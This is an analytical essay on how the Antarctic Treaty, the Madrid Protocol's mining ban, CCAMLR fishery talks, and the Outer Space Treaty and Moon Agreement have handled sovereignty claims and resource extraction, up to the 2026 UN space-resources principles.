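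Any state with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty may send inspectors, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station in Antarctica, and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. States must also announce expeditions and stations in advance. The treaty was the first arms control agreement of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under it while refusing them elsewhere. Inspectors can report what they find but cannot punish anyone. *Polar Apposites*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, reports that in 2018 a Norwegian team was blocked from inspecting the runways at Russia's Novolazarevskaya base.

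The Falklands War is the best evidence that the treaty helped to keep the peace. In 1982 Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, and both had bases on the Antarctic Peninsula. The last Argentine forces surrendered on 20 June at Southern Thule, an island about 60 km north of the treaty area's boundary at 60° S. Neither side carried the war across that line, and during the same months their diplomats attended talks together on Antarctic fishing and minerals. The evidence is limited, since attacking a few huts on the ice would have made little difference to the war and neither side gave up much by leaving them alone.

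The parties meet regularly, and under Article IX a measure takes effect only when every state entitled to vote approves it. The original twelve always have a vote. Any member of the United Nations may join, but a newcomer can vote only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity", such as running a station. By 2024 the treaty had 58 parties, of which 29 could vote. The rule favours states with a practical stake in Antarctica, but it also lets a country gain a veto by building a research station.

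India tried in 1956 and 1958 to bring Antarctica before the United Nations General Assembly. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign there to treat the continent as the common heritage of mankind. The Antarctic Treaty's voting members responded partly by admitting their critics. India joined on 19 August 1983 and had a vote by 12 September. Malaysia joined in 2011 but has no vote. Most of the world's poorer countries have no vote either, and the treaty does not entitle them to a share of anything others might take.

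### The minerals convention that never took effect

The treaty has no rule about mining. This mattered little in 1959, but after the 1973 oil shock governments began to wonder what would happen if someone found oil. The owner of a territory normally licenses mines and collects royalties there, so a single rich deposit could have reopened the disputes that Article IV had set aside.

The parties tried to agree on rules before anyone made a discovery. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 report by the United States Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that political stability was a primary reason for negotiating. It also noted that the United Nations' growing interest had spurred the parties to finish.

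In June 1988, in Wellington, the Antarctic Treaty parties adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Companies could have prospected without a permit. A new commission could have opened an area to exploration only if all its members agreed. A committee of ten states would then have issued permits for that area. The committee would have included any state claiming the area, as well as the United States and the Soviet Union. This would have given claimants some of an owner's influence without requiring other states to recognize their claims.

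The same compromise let any claimant block the convention by refusing to ratify it. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, they considered mining incompatible with protecting a fragile environment that scientists needed for monitoring global change.

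Domestic politics also played a part. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* recounts that Hawke went against his officials' advice, under public pressure and while the opposition leader was also urging a ban. Two oil spills in early 1989 helped the case for a ban. An Argentine supply ship ran aground and leaked fuel off the Peninsula in January, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March.

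A mining ban suited the freeze better than a licensing system did. To license a mine, the parties would have had to decide who sat on the committee, who inspected the work and where the money went, and each decision would have raised the question of who owned the territory. A ban avoided these decisions, and it cost little because no company had a mine to close.

### The mining ban and what may happen from 2048

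The parties negotiated a replacement in under a year and adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources "other than scientific research". States can take some disputes about the Protocol to arbitration, but no tribunal may use it to rule on matters covered by Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. The Protocol took effect on 14 January 1998.

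The ban has no end date, but the procedure for amending it will change in January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect. Many people mistakenly believe that the ban expires then. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, for example, calls it a "fifty-year moratorium".

Until then, every state with a vote must agree to any change. After that date, changes can also be made through a second procedure, which Article 25 sets out step by step. The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces the article in full.

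1. Any voting state may ask for a conference to review the Protocol.
2. The conference may adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the states that had votes in 1991. There were 26 of these, and three-quarters of 26 is 19.5, so at least 20 must agree.
3. An amendment to the mining ban must include a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The rules must protect the interests of every state under Article IV.
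4. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.

The fourth step changes little. Three-quarters of the 29 voting states is 22, and the 26 that must all ratify already exceed that number. Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto after 2048, including all seven claimants, the United States, Russia and China. Only Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, which gained their votes later, would lose their vetoes.

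Article 25 also lets any party withdraw from the Protocol if a conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and the amendment has not taken effect within three years. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. The United States insisted on this provision late in the negotiations. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, a state could give notice in 2051 and leave in 2053. It would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, which does not forbid mining.

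No state could use this exit on its own initiative, because at least 20 of the 26 must first vote to change the ban. Any seven of them can block the change, and there are seven claimants. The greater danger is that most governments at a conference vote to allow some mining, but a few refuse to ratify the change. The majority could then lawfully withdraw, one at a time, and the rules they had drafted would not be in force.

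For now, governments still support the ban, which they reaffirmed in 2016 and at Helsinki in 2023. American officials told Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, that the ban "does not expire in 2048 or any other year" and that three-quarters of the voting states had co-sponsored the Helsinki resolution.

So far, no country has given up profit by making these declarations. In CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, the former American diplomat William Muntean cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that drilling there would make sense only if oil sold for more than $200 a barrel. Oil's highest price until then was about $150, in 2008. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98% of the land, and icebergs the size of small countries drift through the surrounding sea. There is no commercial port, airport or hospital. Muntean adds that the treaty deters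 investors, since a company would have no property right in its deposit and any voting state could inspect its operations.

Muntean considers the natural obstacles much more important than the legal ones. If he is right, the ban has not really been tested yet, and advances in technology could lead to a test well before or well after 2048.

### The thirty-year review that nobody requested

Under Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty, any voting state could call a conference to review the treaty once thirty years had passed from June 1961. If the conference approved an amendment that did not take effect within two years, a state could leave. The treaty runs indefinitely, though some people took the clause for an expiry date, as others later did with 2048.

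There is little evidence for one plausible explanation of the clause, that the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources were worth and wanted to revisit the treaty once they did. Article XII gives no reason for the thirty years. The American position paper of 1959 lists the provisions the United States required and those it only wanted, and neither list mentions minerals. The negotiators also had some knowledge of the continent's resources, since Ernest Shackleton's expedition had found coal there in 1908.

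Disagreement about sovereignty explains the clause at least as well. In 1948 Chile wanted a standstill of five years or more, followed by a final settlement. By 1959 a settlement looked remote, and a government reluctant to bind itself forever could more easily accept an indefinite freeze if it had a chance to reopen the terms. Antonello (2019), in *The Antarctic Treaty as a temporal order*, argues that time, along with physical access to the region, has been central to what Antarctic diplomats negotiate. Ignorance probably did make the freeze easier to sign, because no claimant knew of valuable deposits it was leaving in the ground, but that alone does not explain why the review came after thirty years.

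The Antarctic Treaty has allowed states to request a review conference since 23 June 1991, but none has done so in the 35 years since. The parties settled the question of minerals in a separate protocol less than four months after that date. A review conference would have opened the whole treaty to renegotiation, including Article IV, which freezes the sovereignty claims, and no claimant could be sure that its position would be as strong afterwards.

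### Seabed claims, surveys and new stations

The law of the sea has created a problem that the negotiators of 1959 did not foresee, much as it did around Svalbard. States that want rights over their continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must submit evidence to a United Nations commission. If Australia owns part of Antarctica, it also has a continental shelf there. Other states may say Australia is enlarging its territorial claim if it makes a submission for that shelf, but it may seem to doubt its own title if it doesn't.

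In 2004 Australia sent the UN Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf data on its Antarctic shelf but asked it not to examine them yet. Norway did the same in 2009. Argentina included its Antarctic shelf in its submission that year without making such a request, and the commission did not examine that part. Britain, France and New Zealand reserved the right to submit later, and Chile filed in 2022. The United States, Russia and others replied that they recognised no Antarctic claims and therefore no Antarctic shelves. The claimants answer that rights to a shelf come automatically with land and so are not new. Australia's approach applies the freeze at sea by preserving its claim without asking anyone to rule on it.

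Russian surveys test the mining ban more directly. In February 2020 a Russian company announced that it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential hydrocarbon resources in the Southern Ocean. That is nearly twice Saudi Arabia's proven oil reserves, but it is an estimate of what the rocks might hold, and much of it might be impossible to extract. Daily Maverick covered protests in Cape Town in January 2023, when the Russian survey ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* arrived.

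Russia can defend such voyages as scientific research, which the Protocol permits. The seismic equipment used to study the history of the ice sheet also locates rock that may contain oil, so an inspector cannot tell from the equipment whether a voyage is for science or prospecting. The handling of the results is a better indication, because under Article III of the treaty states are to exchange their scientific findings and make them freely available as far as feasible. If a state mining company keeps the data to itself, the survey looks more like prospecting.

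Countries also continue to open new stations. China opened its fifth station in February 2024, on the Ross Sea coast, in the sector that New Zealand claims. A station supports research, secures its owner's vote, and would be a useful foothold if the rules on mining ever changed. Article IV stops the owner from acquiring territory by building one, but it doesn't reduce the other advantages of being there first.

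### The deadlock over the Southern Ocean

Fishing is a harder test than mining, because Antarctic krill already have buyers. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, and companies turn them into fish feed and dietary supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), created by a 1980 convention, regulates the catch. Its members, 26 states and the European Union, decide by consensus at annual meetings in Hobart, Tasmania.

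In 2009 CCAMLR's members committed to a system of marine reserves around Antarctica. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that they have created only two, near the South Orkney Islands and in the Ross Sea. The latest talks ended on 30 October 2026 without a new reserve or new rules for krill, for the tenth year in a row. In earlier years China and Russia blocked most of the proposals. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) notes that the governments are running out of time to meet a global target of protecting 30% of the oceans.

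Argentina and Chile claim the same waters off the Antarctic Peninsula, but their rivalry has not stopped them from working together on a marine reserve there, with support from Brazil and Uruguay. With the other proposed reserves, it would protect 26% of the Southern Ocean. The two governments can cooperate because, under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a reserve cannot be used as evidence of who owns the coast.

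The existing catch limit still works. Walters (2026), in *The krill crisis*, reports that the fleet reached it on 12 August and the fishery had to close more than three months before the season's end, for the second year running. But the limit covers a huge area. Until 2024, another rule divided the catch among four zones so that ships could not take too much from the places where penguins and whales feed. The members could not agree to renew that rule when it expired, so ships may now concentrate on the best grounds near the Peninsula. A campaign statement that appeared as Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) describes momentum for a breakthrough in 2027, but ten years of failure give little reason for optimism.

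Kelly's *Antarctica beyond Consensus*, a conference paper on governing the continent, argues that the structure which once encouraged restraint now serves "to delay, block, and hollow out decision-making". The criticism is fair about fishing. A state with a krill fleet loses nothing when talks fail, because its ships can keep fishing under the old rules. It need not offer anything in return for agreement, and the other members cannot outvote it.

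The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), in *The Antarctic Treaty – What Happens in 2048?*, points out that the same difficulty in reaching agreement protects the mining ban, since governments that cannot agree on a marine reserve are unlikely to agree on rules for mining. Because decisions require unanimity, a single objection can keep the mining ban in force. A single objection was also enough to end the rule that spread out the krill catch, because that rule, unlike the mining ban, had an end date.

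Defenders of consensus also argue that it keeps every important state inside the system. No claimant would have signed the treaty in 1959 if the others could outvote it on a matter affecting its claim, and the superpowers would not have signed either. This argument is convincing for sovereignty but less so for krill, where a majority could set a catch limit without affecting any state's title. Even then, a state that lost the vote might leave.

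The International Whaling Commission, which can change its catch rules by a three-quarters majority, voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but it stopped whaling in the Antarctic, so its departure did not harm the Southern Ocean. A krill-fishing state that left CCAMLR would be more likely to keep fishing in the Southern Ocean, because the krill are there and no coastal state there has an undisputed right to send the fishing ships away.

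## The ban on national ownership of outer space, 1967 to 2026

Seven governments already claimed parts of Antarctica when negotiations over it began, so they would accept only a freeze on their claims. Nobody had claimed the Moon, so the United States, the Soviet Union and the other signatories of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could agree that no state may acquire the Moon, the planets or any other part of space.

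The superpowers had been moving towards such a rule since September 1959, when a Soviet probe carrying metal pennants with the state emblem struck the Moon. Days later a reporter in Washington asked Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether the pennants amounted to a claim, and he answered that the question reflected capitalist thinking. In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that states agree not to claim celestial bodies, citing the Antarctic Treaty as a model. The Assembly adopted the idea unanimously in 1963 in a non-binding declaration.

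President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty in May 1966, and the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts that June. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of outer space. The UN General Assembly endorsed an agreed text in December.

### Why neither superpower wanted a race for title

When governments signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, nobody knew who would send people to the Moon first. Both superpowers had landed robots there in 1966 and were building rockets large enough to carry a crew. On the evening of the signing, a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a ground test, and no American flew in space again until October 1968.

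A rough calculation shows why this uncertainty favoured a ban. Suppose that owning the Moon would bring a government a gain G, that seeing its rival own it would cost L, and that it puts its own chance of arriving first at p. Leaving the Moon to the first taker is better than a ban only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

In 1967 the Moon held nothing that anyone could sell, so the gain from winning a race to claim it (G) was small. The loss from losing (L) was larger, because the loser would face humiliation and perhaps a hostile base. If L was three times G, a government would prefer a race only if it was more than 75% sure of winning, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had grounds for such confidence.

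The ban also protected satellites. A state owns the airspace above its territory, and if the same rule had applied higher up, every pass of a spy satellite over another country would have been a trespass. The Soviet Union objected to American spy satellites until about 1963, by which time it had its own. Both governments also wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and military bases off the Moon. President Johnson was also looking for ways to limit spending during the Vietnam War.

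Weighing these reasons against each other is partly guesswork, but the United States' conduct after it won the race to the Moon was largely consistent with them. In 1969 Congress ordered Apollo crews to plant the American flag and no other, and stated in the same law that planting it was not a claim of sovereignty.

Unlike Spain and Portugal in 1494, both superpowers were unsure of winning and wanted protection in case they lost, so the 1967 bargain is closer to the one RAND describes. But only two states were racing to the Moon. The others had no early prospect of reaching it, and they needed the treaty to promise that the winner would not shut them out.

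### Free use, no title and a year's notice

Article I of the treaty allows all states to explore and use space "without discrimination of any kind" and gives them free access to every area of the Moon and planets. (The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs reproduces the full treaty in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*.) States must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, because it is "the province of all mankind". The negotiators did not specify what a state that profits from space owes to the others. Before the United States ratified the treaty, the Senate's foreign relations committee recorded its understanding that the country would decide for itself how to share the benefits.

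Under Article II, no state may appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". Effective occupation therefore gives a state no title, even if it runs a base on the Moon for a century. If the treaty ended, no old claims would revive, unlike in Antarctica.

Article VI, which covers companies, was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for private business. It makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. Article II refers only to "national" appropriation, but most lawyers conclude that a company cannot acquire territory that its government is forbidden to own. After a NASA probe landed on the asteroid Eros in 2001, an American named Gregory Nemitz said that he owned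 the asteroid and sent the agency a $20 parking bill. He later sued, and a federal court dismissed the case.

Leaving the treaty is easy. Under Article XVI, a state need only notify the three governments that keep the treaty's records (Britain, Russia and the United States), and its withdrawal takes effect one year later. By contrast, a state that wants to escape the Antarctic mining ban must first persuade a conference to change it. A lunar base takes many years to build, so a government that meant to claim the land could give notice while its rocket was still being built. The twelve-month notice clause in the Oregon agreement had the same weakness.

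No state has used Article XVI to withdraw from the treaty. Many lawyers now regard non-appropriation as customary law, which would bind a state even after it left. A state that withdrew would also free its rivals from their treaty duties towards its satellites and crews. Changing the treaty is harder than leaving it, because under Article XV an amendment binds only the states that accept it. That rule would hamper any reform, including the changes some writers now propose because of AI.

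### Who owns ice from a lunar crater

Under Article II, nobody owns the Moon, but the treaty has no rule about who owns material dug out of it. The first real dispute may well be over ice near the Moon's south pole, where some craters never receive sunlight and water has stayed frozen for perhaps billions of years. A crew could drink the water, breathe its oxygen or turn it into rocket fuel. Ünüvar (2025), in *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities*, describes growing competition between scientists and businesses for this region, since both value the same deposits.

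Suppose a state licenses a company to mine one of these craters. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into another such crater, Cabeus, and the impact threw up soil that was about 5.6% water by weight. At that concentration, the company must process roughly 180 tonnes of soil to get 10 tonnes of water, which it can split into 8.9 tonnes of oxygen and 1.1 tonnes of hydrogen and sell as fuel.

| Stage | If states may allow ownership of extracted material | If Article II forbids it |
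|---|---|---|
| The company lands and drills test holes | Lawful with its state's authorisation | Lawful with its state's authorisation |
| The ice is still in the ground | Nobody owns it | Nobody owns it |
| The ice is in the company's tank | The company owns it | The company holds it without title |
| The company sells fuel | An ordinary sale | The company has no title to pass on |
| A rival's rover enters the crater | The company cannot evict it | The company cannot evict it |

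The two readings differ only from the moment the ice leaves the ground. That is enough to decide whether anyone will finance the mine.

Lawyers who favour ownership of extracted resources argue that Article II bars the appropriation of outer space and celestial bodies as places, but not of materials taken from them, such as water. They add that the freedom of "use" in Article I would mean little if users could not keep anything. They usually compare space to the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no state owns the water. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban was meant to prevent conflict over rival territorial claims and does not extend to exploiting non-living resources.

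They also rely on what states have done. Apollo crews brought back 382 kg of rock and soil, which the United States has treated as its own ever since. Three Soviet probes returned about 300 grams, and a few grains of that sold at a New York auction in 1993 for $442,500. Other governments did not protest against the American claim of ownership or the sale.

Lawyers on the other side reply that "by any other means" is deliberately broad, and that taking permanent and exclusive control of part of the Moon appropriates it. Their strongest example is a small asteroid. If a company may own whatever it extracts, it could grind up the entire asteroid and own all the pieces, although nobody could have owned it whole. They reject the comparison with fishing because lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself on any human timescale. The samples prove little in their view, since Article I protects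 scientific investigation separately and taking such small amounts of rock deprives nobody of anything. They also ask how a state can grant title to something on land where it has no authority. The Island of Palmas arbitrator made the same objection to Spain's treaty with the United States.

The last argument is the weakest. A state can recognise that a fisherman owns his catch without owning the ocean, and it can likewise recognise its citizens' ownership of what they extract in space. The wording supports the case for ownership more strongly than the case against it, at least for modest quantities. The argument from purpose is more evenly balanced than Su's summary suggests. If the aim was to prevent conflict over territory, a scramble for the ice in one crater could cause much the same conflict even if nobody claimed the ground.

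*Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts. No court has ruled on it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice can help settle a treaty's meaning if it shows that they agree on it. A country that passes a space mining law is therefore also trying to settle what Article II means, and governments that disagree have a reason to object early.

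### The Moon Agreement's postponed regime

In May 1971 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN to prepare a separate treaty on the Moon and attached a draft, according to Dula's early article on the treaty. Negotiators agreed on most of the text fairly soon, but the talks took eight years. Developing countries wanted the treaty to apply the principle of the common heritage of mankind, which they were also defending in the talks on the deep seabed. The Soviet Union resisted it for most of the decade.

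The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, applies to every body in the solar system except the Earth. Under Article 11, the Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, and no state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place". Supporters of mining think the words "in place" imply that resources may become property once someone removes them.

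The negotiators could not agree on who would license mines or how to divide the profits, so they put the matter off. The parties commit to setting up an international regime for the Moon's resources when their exploitation "is about to become feasible". The regime must provide for safe and orderly development and for an equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that explored the Moon. Until then, scientific missions may collect samples and use lunar material to support themselves.

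The Moon Agreement thus defers the rules for mining until mining becomes "feasible", instead of until a set date. This was attractive because nobody in 1979 could know whether mining was twenty years away or two hundred, and rules written that early might have been useless. But the negotiators did not specify who decides when mining is feasible, or whether "feasible" means technically possible or profitable, which could be decades apart for lunar ice.

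The timing also removes the advantage of negotiating before states know who stands to gain. By the time mining is about to become feasible, everyone will know which states have the landers and which craters have the ice. The states that are ahead will then have the least reason to share, and they can let the talks drag on, since the agreement includes no default rules if negotiations fail. Lawyers disagree on whether mining may begin before the regime exists. The text has no explicit moratorium, but a company would take a considerable risk by investing before it knew the terms.

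Article 18 required the General Assembly to consider whether to review the agreement ten years after it took effect in 1984. The Assembly did so in 1994 and changed nothing. A third of the parties can also request a review conference, if a majority agrees. With 17 parties, six would have to request it and nine would have to agree.

### Why the space powers stayed out

American diplomats helped write the Moon Agreement, and the Carter administration at first seemed likely to sign it. The L5 Society, a group of space-colony enthusiasts, hired a lobbyist to stop it. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose it. Critics feared that the regime the agreement called for would resemble the seabed mining authority then under negotiation, which would charge fees, require technology transfers and give control to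 a majority made up of countries that had never launched anything into space. The administration dropped the agreement, and later ones did not revive it. The Soviet Union did not sign either, and China has never joined.

The incentives would have discouraged states from joining even without the lobbying. A state that could mine the Moon would give up part of its profits in return for access that the Outer Space Treaty already guaranteed it. Other states had the most to gain from the agreement, but they would receive a share of those profits only if the mining states joined, so they could not make it work by themselves.

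Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) defend the Moon Agreement, arguing that most criticism of it is unjustified and that the criticism is aimed almost exclusively at the common heritage principle and its apparent effect on property rights. They cite the colonisation of foreign lands as a reason to settle the rules first, and add that clear rules would attract investors as well as prevent conflict. This argument would be more persuasive if the agreement contained those rules. Article 11 provides for a future equitable regime but specifies no tax rate or lease length.

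The United Nations' official membership record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Türkiye. France and India signed the agreement but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023 and left a year later, the only state to do so. Six months before giving notice, it had signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles that endorses the use of space resources. Finnigan (2023), who welcomed the withdrawal, suggests that Article 11 was the reason. That is plausible, but Australia was among the first to sign the Accords and has stayed in the Moon Agreement, so a government can evidently accept both.

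### The equatorial states and the geostationary orbit

One part of space was already valuable in the 1970s. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, which is ideal for broadcasting. There is only one such orbit, and satellites that use the same frequencies must stay far enough apart to avoid interference.

In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá and claimed the segments of the geostationary orbit above them as their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it, and that Article II does not apply because the Outer Space Treaty does not define where space begins. The argument from gravity was weak, since the whole planet's mass holds a satellite in orbit, not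 just the part beneath it. They had a better case when they complained about fairness, because rich countries were filling the orbit on a first-come, first-served basis and the rule that nobody owned it did nothing to stop them.

Other states rejected the claim and kept placing satellites where they chose. The equatorial countries and their allies did win a concession at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. In 1988 it adopted a plan that reserves at least one orbital position in certain frequency bands for every member country.

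Colombia still claims its segment of the orbit. When it finally ratified the Outer Space Treaty on 21 March 2024, it declared that the segment "is part of Colombia". According to a UK government list of parties and declarations, France, Germany and Britain objected in early 2025, each replying that the declaration was incompatible with the treaty's purpose and had no effect on Colombia's obligations. The episode is modest evidence for the strength of Article II, because the three governments gave up nothing by objecting and Colombia has no means of enforcing its claim. But it does show that governments still defend the ban after more than half a century.

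### The American law of 2015 and its imitators

In November 2015 the United States passed a law entitling its citizens to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any space resource, but only once they have obtained it. Congress added that the United States was not asserting sovereignty or ownership over any celestial body. The law in effect adopted the first of the two readings and left Article II intact. Russia protested at the UN, but other governments copied the idea.

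Luxembourg, hoping to attract mining start-ups, passed a similar law in 2017. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2019 and Japan in 2021. *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws* (Mak, 2025) includes Italy's space law of June 2025 in a growing group of national laws and agreements on commercial space mining.

In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, the lawyer Brian Israel argues that commentators have focused too much on the content of the American law. He thinks the law matters more as a sign of a structural change in how space law is made, and by whom. The superpowers could write the 1967 treaty largely between themselves. Many more governments and companies now operate in space, and a country can pass its own law without waiting for the others to agree.

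The business these laws were meant to encourage has been slow to appear. ESIL cites an estimate that mining the ten most cost-effective asteroids would yield a profit of $1.5 trillion, but such figures depend on metal prices holding even as supply soars. *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law*, a post on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, reported a view that robotic mining was at least 20 to 25 years away. The two best-known American asteroid companies ran short of money, and other firms bought them in 2018 and 2019.

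In 2020 NASA tried to set a precedent cheaply for the sale of lunar material. It offered four contracts, for between $1 and $15,000 each, to companies that would collect a little lunar soil and transfer ownership to the agency on the Moon. Landers from one contractor, the Japanese company ispace, crashed in April 2023 and June 2025. Another contractor's rover reached the Moon in March 2025 but could not leave its lander, which had fallen over. Lunar material also has some real customers. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of lunar helium-3, a gas used in very cold refrigerators, from a Seattle company that hoped to deliver it by 2029.

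### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. The Accords are not binding, but they go beyond the Outer Space Treaty on two points. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agree to use safety zones around mines or bases, where the operator announces what it is doing and others coordinate with it before they enter.

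NASA (2026) announced in September 2026 that Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had brought the number of Artemis Accords signatories to 76. Oman had become the 61st in January (*Oman signed the Artemis Accords*, 2026), so fifteen more countries joined in eight months. Russia and China have not signed. They are planning their own lunar research station, and in 2020 the head of the Russian space agency compared the American approach to the invasion of Iraq.

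Safety zones have a basis in Article IX of the treaty, which requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult the others before any activity that they have reason to think could cause harmful interference. A landing rocket throws dust and gravel across a wide area at high speed, so anyone planning to land near a mine ought to warn its owner. Under the Accords, the zones are temporary, and states that set them up must respect free access to all parts of the Moon.

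In the case of the ice mine, the company's government might announce a safety zone two kilometres in radius. The zone would cover about 12.6 square kilometres, a trivial part of the Moon, but it could include the only easy slope into the crater and the nearest ridge with enough sunlight for solar panels. A rival may enter in theory, but if each visit requires negotiation and the mine operates for thirty years, the zone becomes hard to distinguish from a possession. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues pointed out that even a scientific instrument could have this effect. A state could put a delicate radio telescope on one of the few polar ridges with almost constant sunlight and oblige everyone else to stay away without breaking any rule.

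In 2022 NASA published a list of candidate landing regions near the Moon's south pole, several of which overlapped with sites Chinese scientists had proposed for their own missions. In the summer of 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar nuclear reactor. One of his stated reasons was that the first country to install one could declare a keep-out zone and hamper American plans. The treaty was supposed to remove such rewards for arriving first.

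### The UN's draft principles

States that dislike both the Moon Agreement and the Accords have been seeking a third approach at the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus. In 2021 the committee set up a working group on space resources. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group is to draft a set of recommended principles by 2027. The General Assembly might then adopt them, but they would not be binding. The group's chair is Steven Freeland, one of the three scholars who defended the Moon Agreement in 2010.

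The first draft appeared in March 2025. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), the July version, separated the points on which delegates broadly shared an understanding from those on which they did not. They more or less agreed that mining must not amount to national appropriation, which repeats Article II, but they did not agree on what that article means. A sentence stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" went into the second group, with several competing phrases in brackets. So did temporary safety zones, the sharing of benefits and an international licensing system.

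Delegations disagree widely about the text in these brackets. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*, Mexico praised the first draft at the 2025 session and insisted on shared benefit and non-appropriation. One delegation proposed a special international body to make sure miners comply with the law. Another submitted its own text, which cites the Accords with approval and says that the principles should give investors predictability. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), by the space settlement advocacy group Space Renaissance International, lists the sentence on extraction among four proposals that still lacked a common understanding in October 2025.

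The group met eight times during the subcommittee's April 2026 session. According to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Freeland then reported that the group would hold up to six more meetings before the following spring and aim for consensus by 2027. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, writes that a consolidated draft published in September 2026 selected, combined or removed many of the earlier alternatives. He thinks the principles may well become the foundations of an international law of space resources. Governments can still change the text, and any member of the committee can block it.

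If the principles succeed, states will have done something close to what Article 11 of the Moon Agreement requires, which is to negotiate rules shortly before mining begins. But they will have done it outside that agreement and without any obligation to share the proceeds.

### Whether the ban has held

Article II has an excellent record as a ban on sovereignty claims. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, using a UN list from January 2024. None of the states able to reach the Moon has claimed any of it, and no state has left the treaty. The best evidence comes from 1969 to 1972, when the United States landed six crews, had no rival on the surface and still claimed nothing. Even this evidence is limited, because a claim would have brought the United States no income and much hostility.

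The ban also survived in geostationary orbit, which was a harder case because the orbit was so valuable. But the states that wanted to break the ban were the ones without satellites. It suited the states that had them, because it kept the countries beneath the orbit from charging rent. The treaty has not yet been tested in a case where a powerful state would gain a lot by claiming territory, and nobody has taken anything from the Moon except samples.

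Critics of the present arrangement disagree about what is wrong with it. *Star Wars* (2025), from the British think tank Common Wealth, argues that wealthy countries and corporations are trying to rewrite international law to privatise space, one of humanity's few remaining commons. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, worries that companies may lose investment because the ownership of resources has no stable legal foundation. Both concerns arise because the negotiators left that ownership unsettled in 1967. Common Wealth is right that a handful of governments have been filling the gap with national laws and voluntary accords. It is less clear that this breaks the treaty, since those governments still deny that they own the ground and can make a respectable argument from the text that resources are a separate matter.

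Defenders of the ban can reply that it had a limited purpose. It kept the United States and the Soviet Union from claiming sectors of the Moon during the Cold War, without an inspection agency or a budget. A mining dispute over a crater at the Moon's south pole would at least begin with both sides agreeing that neither owns it.

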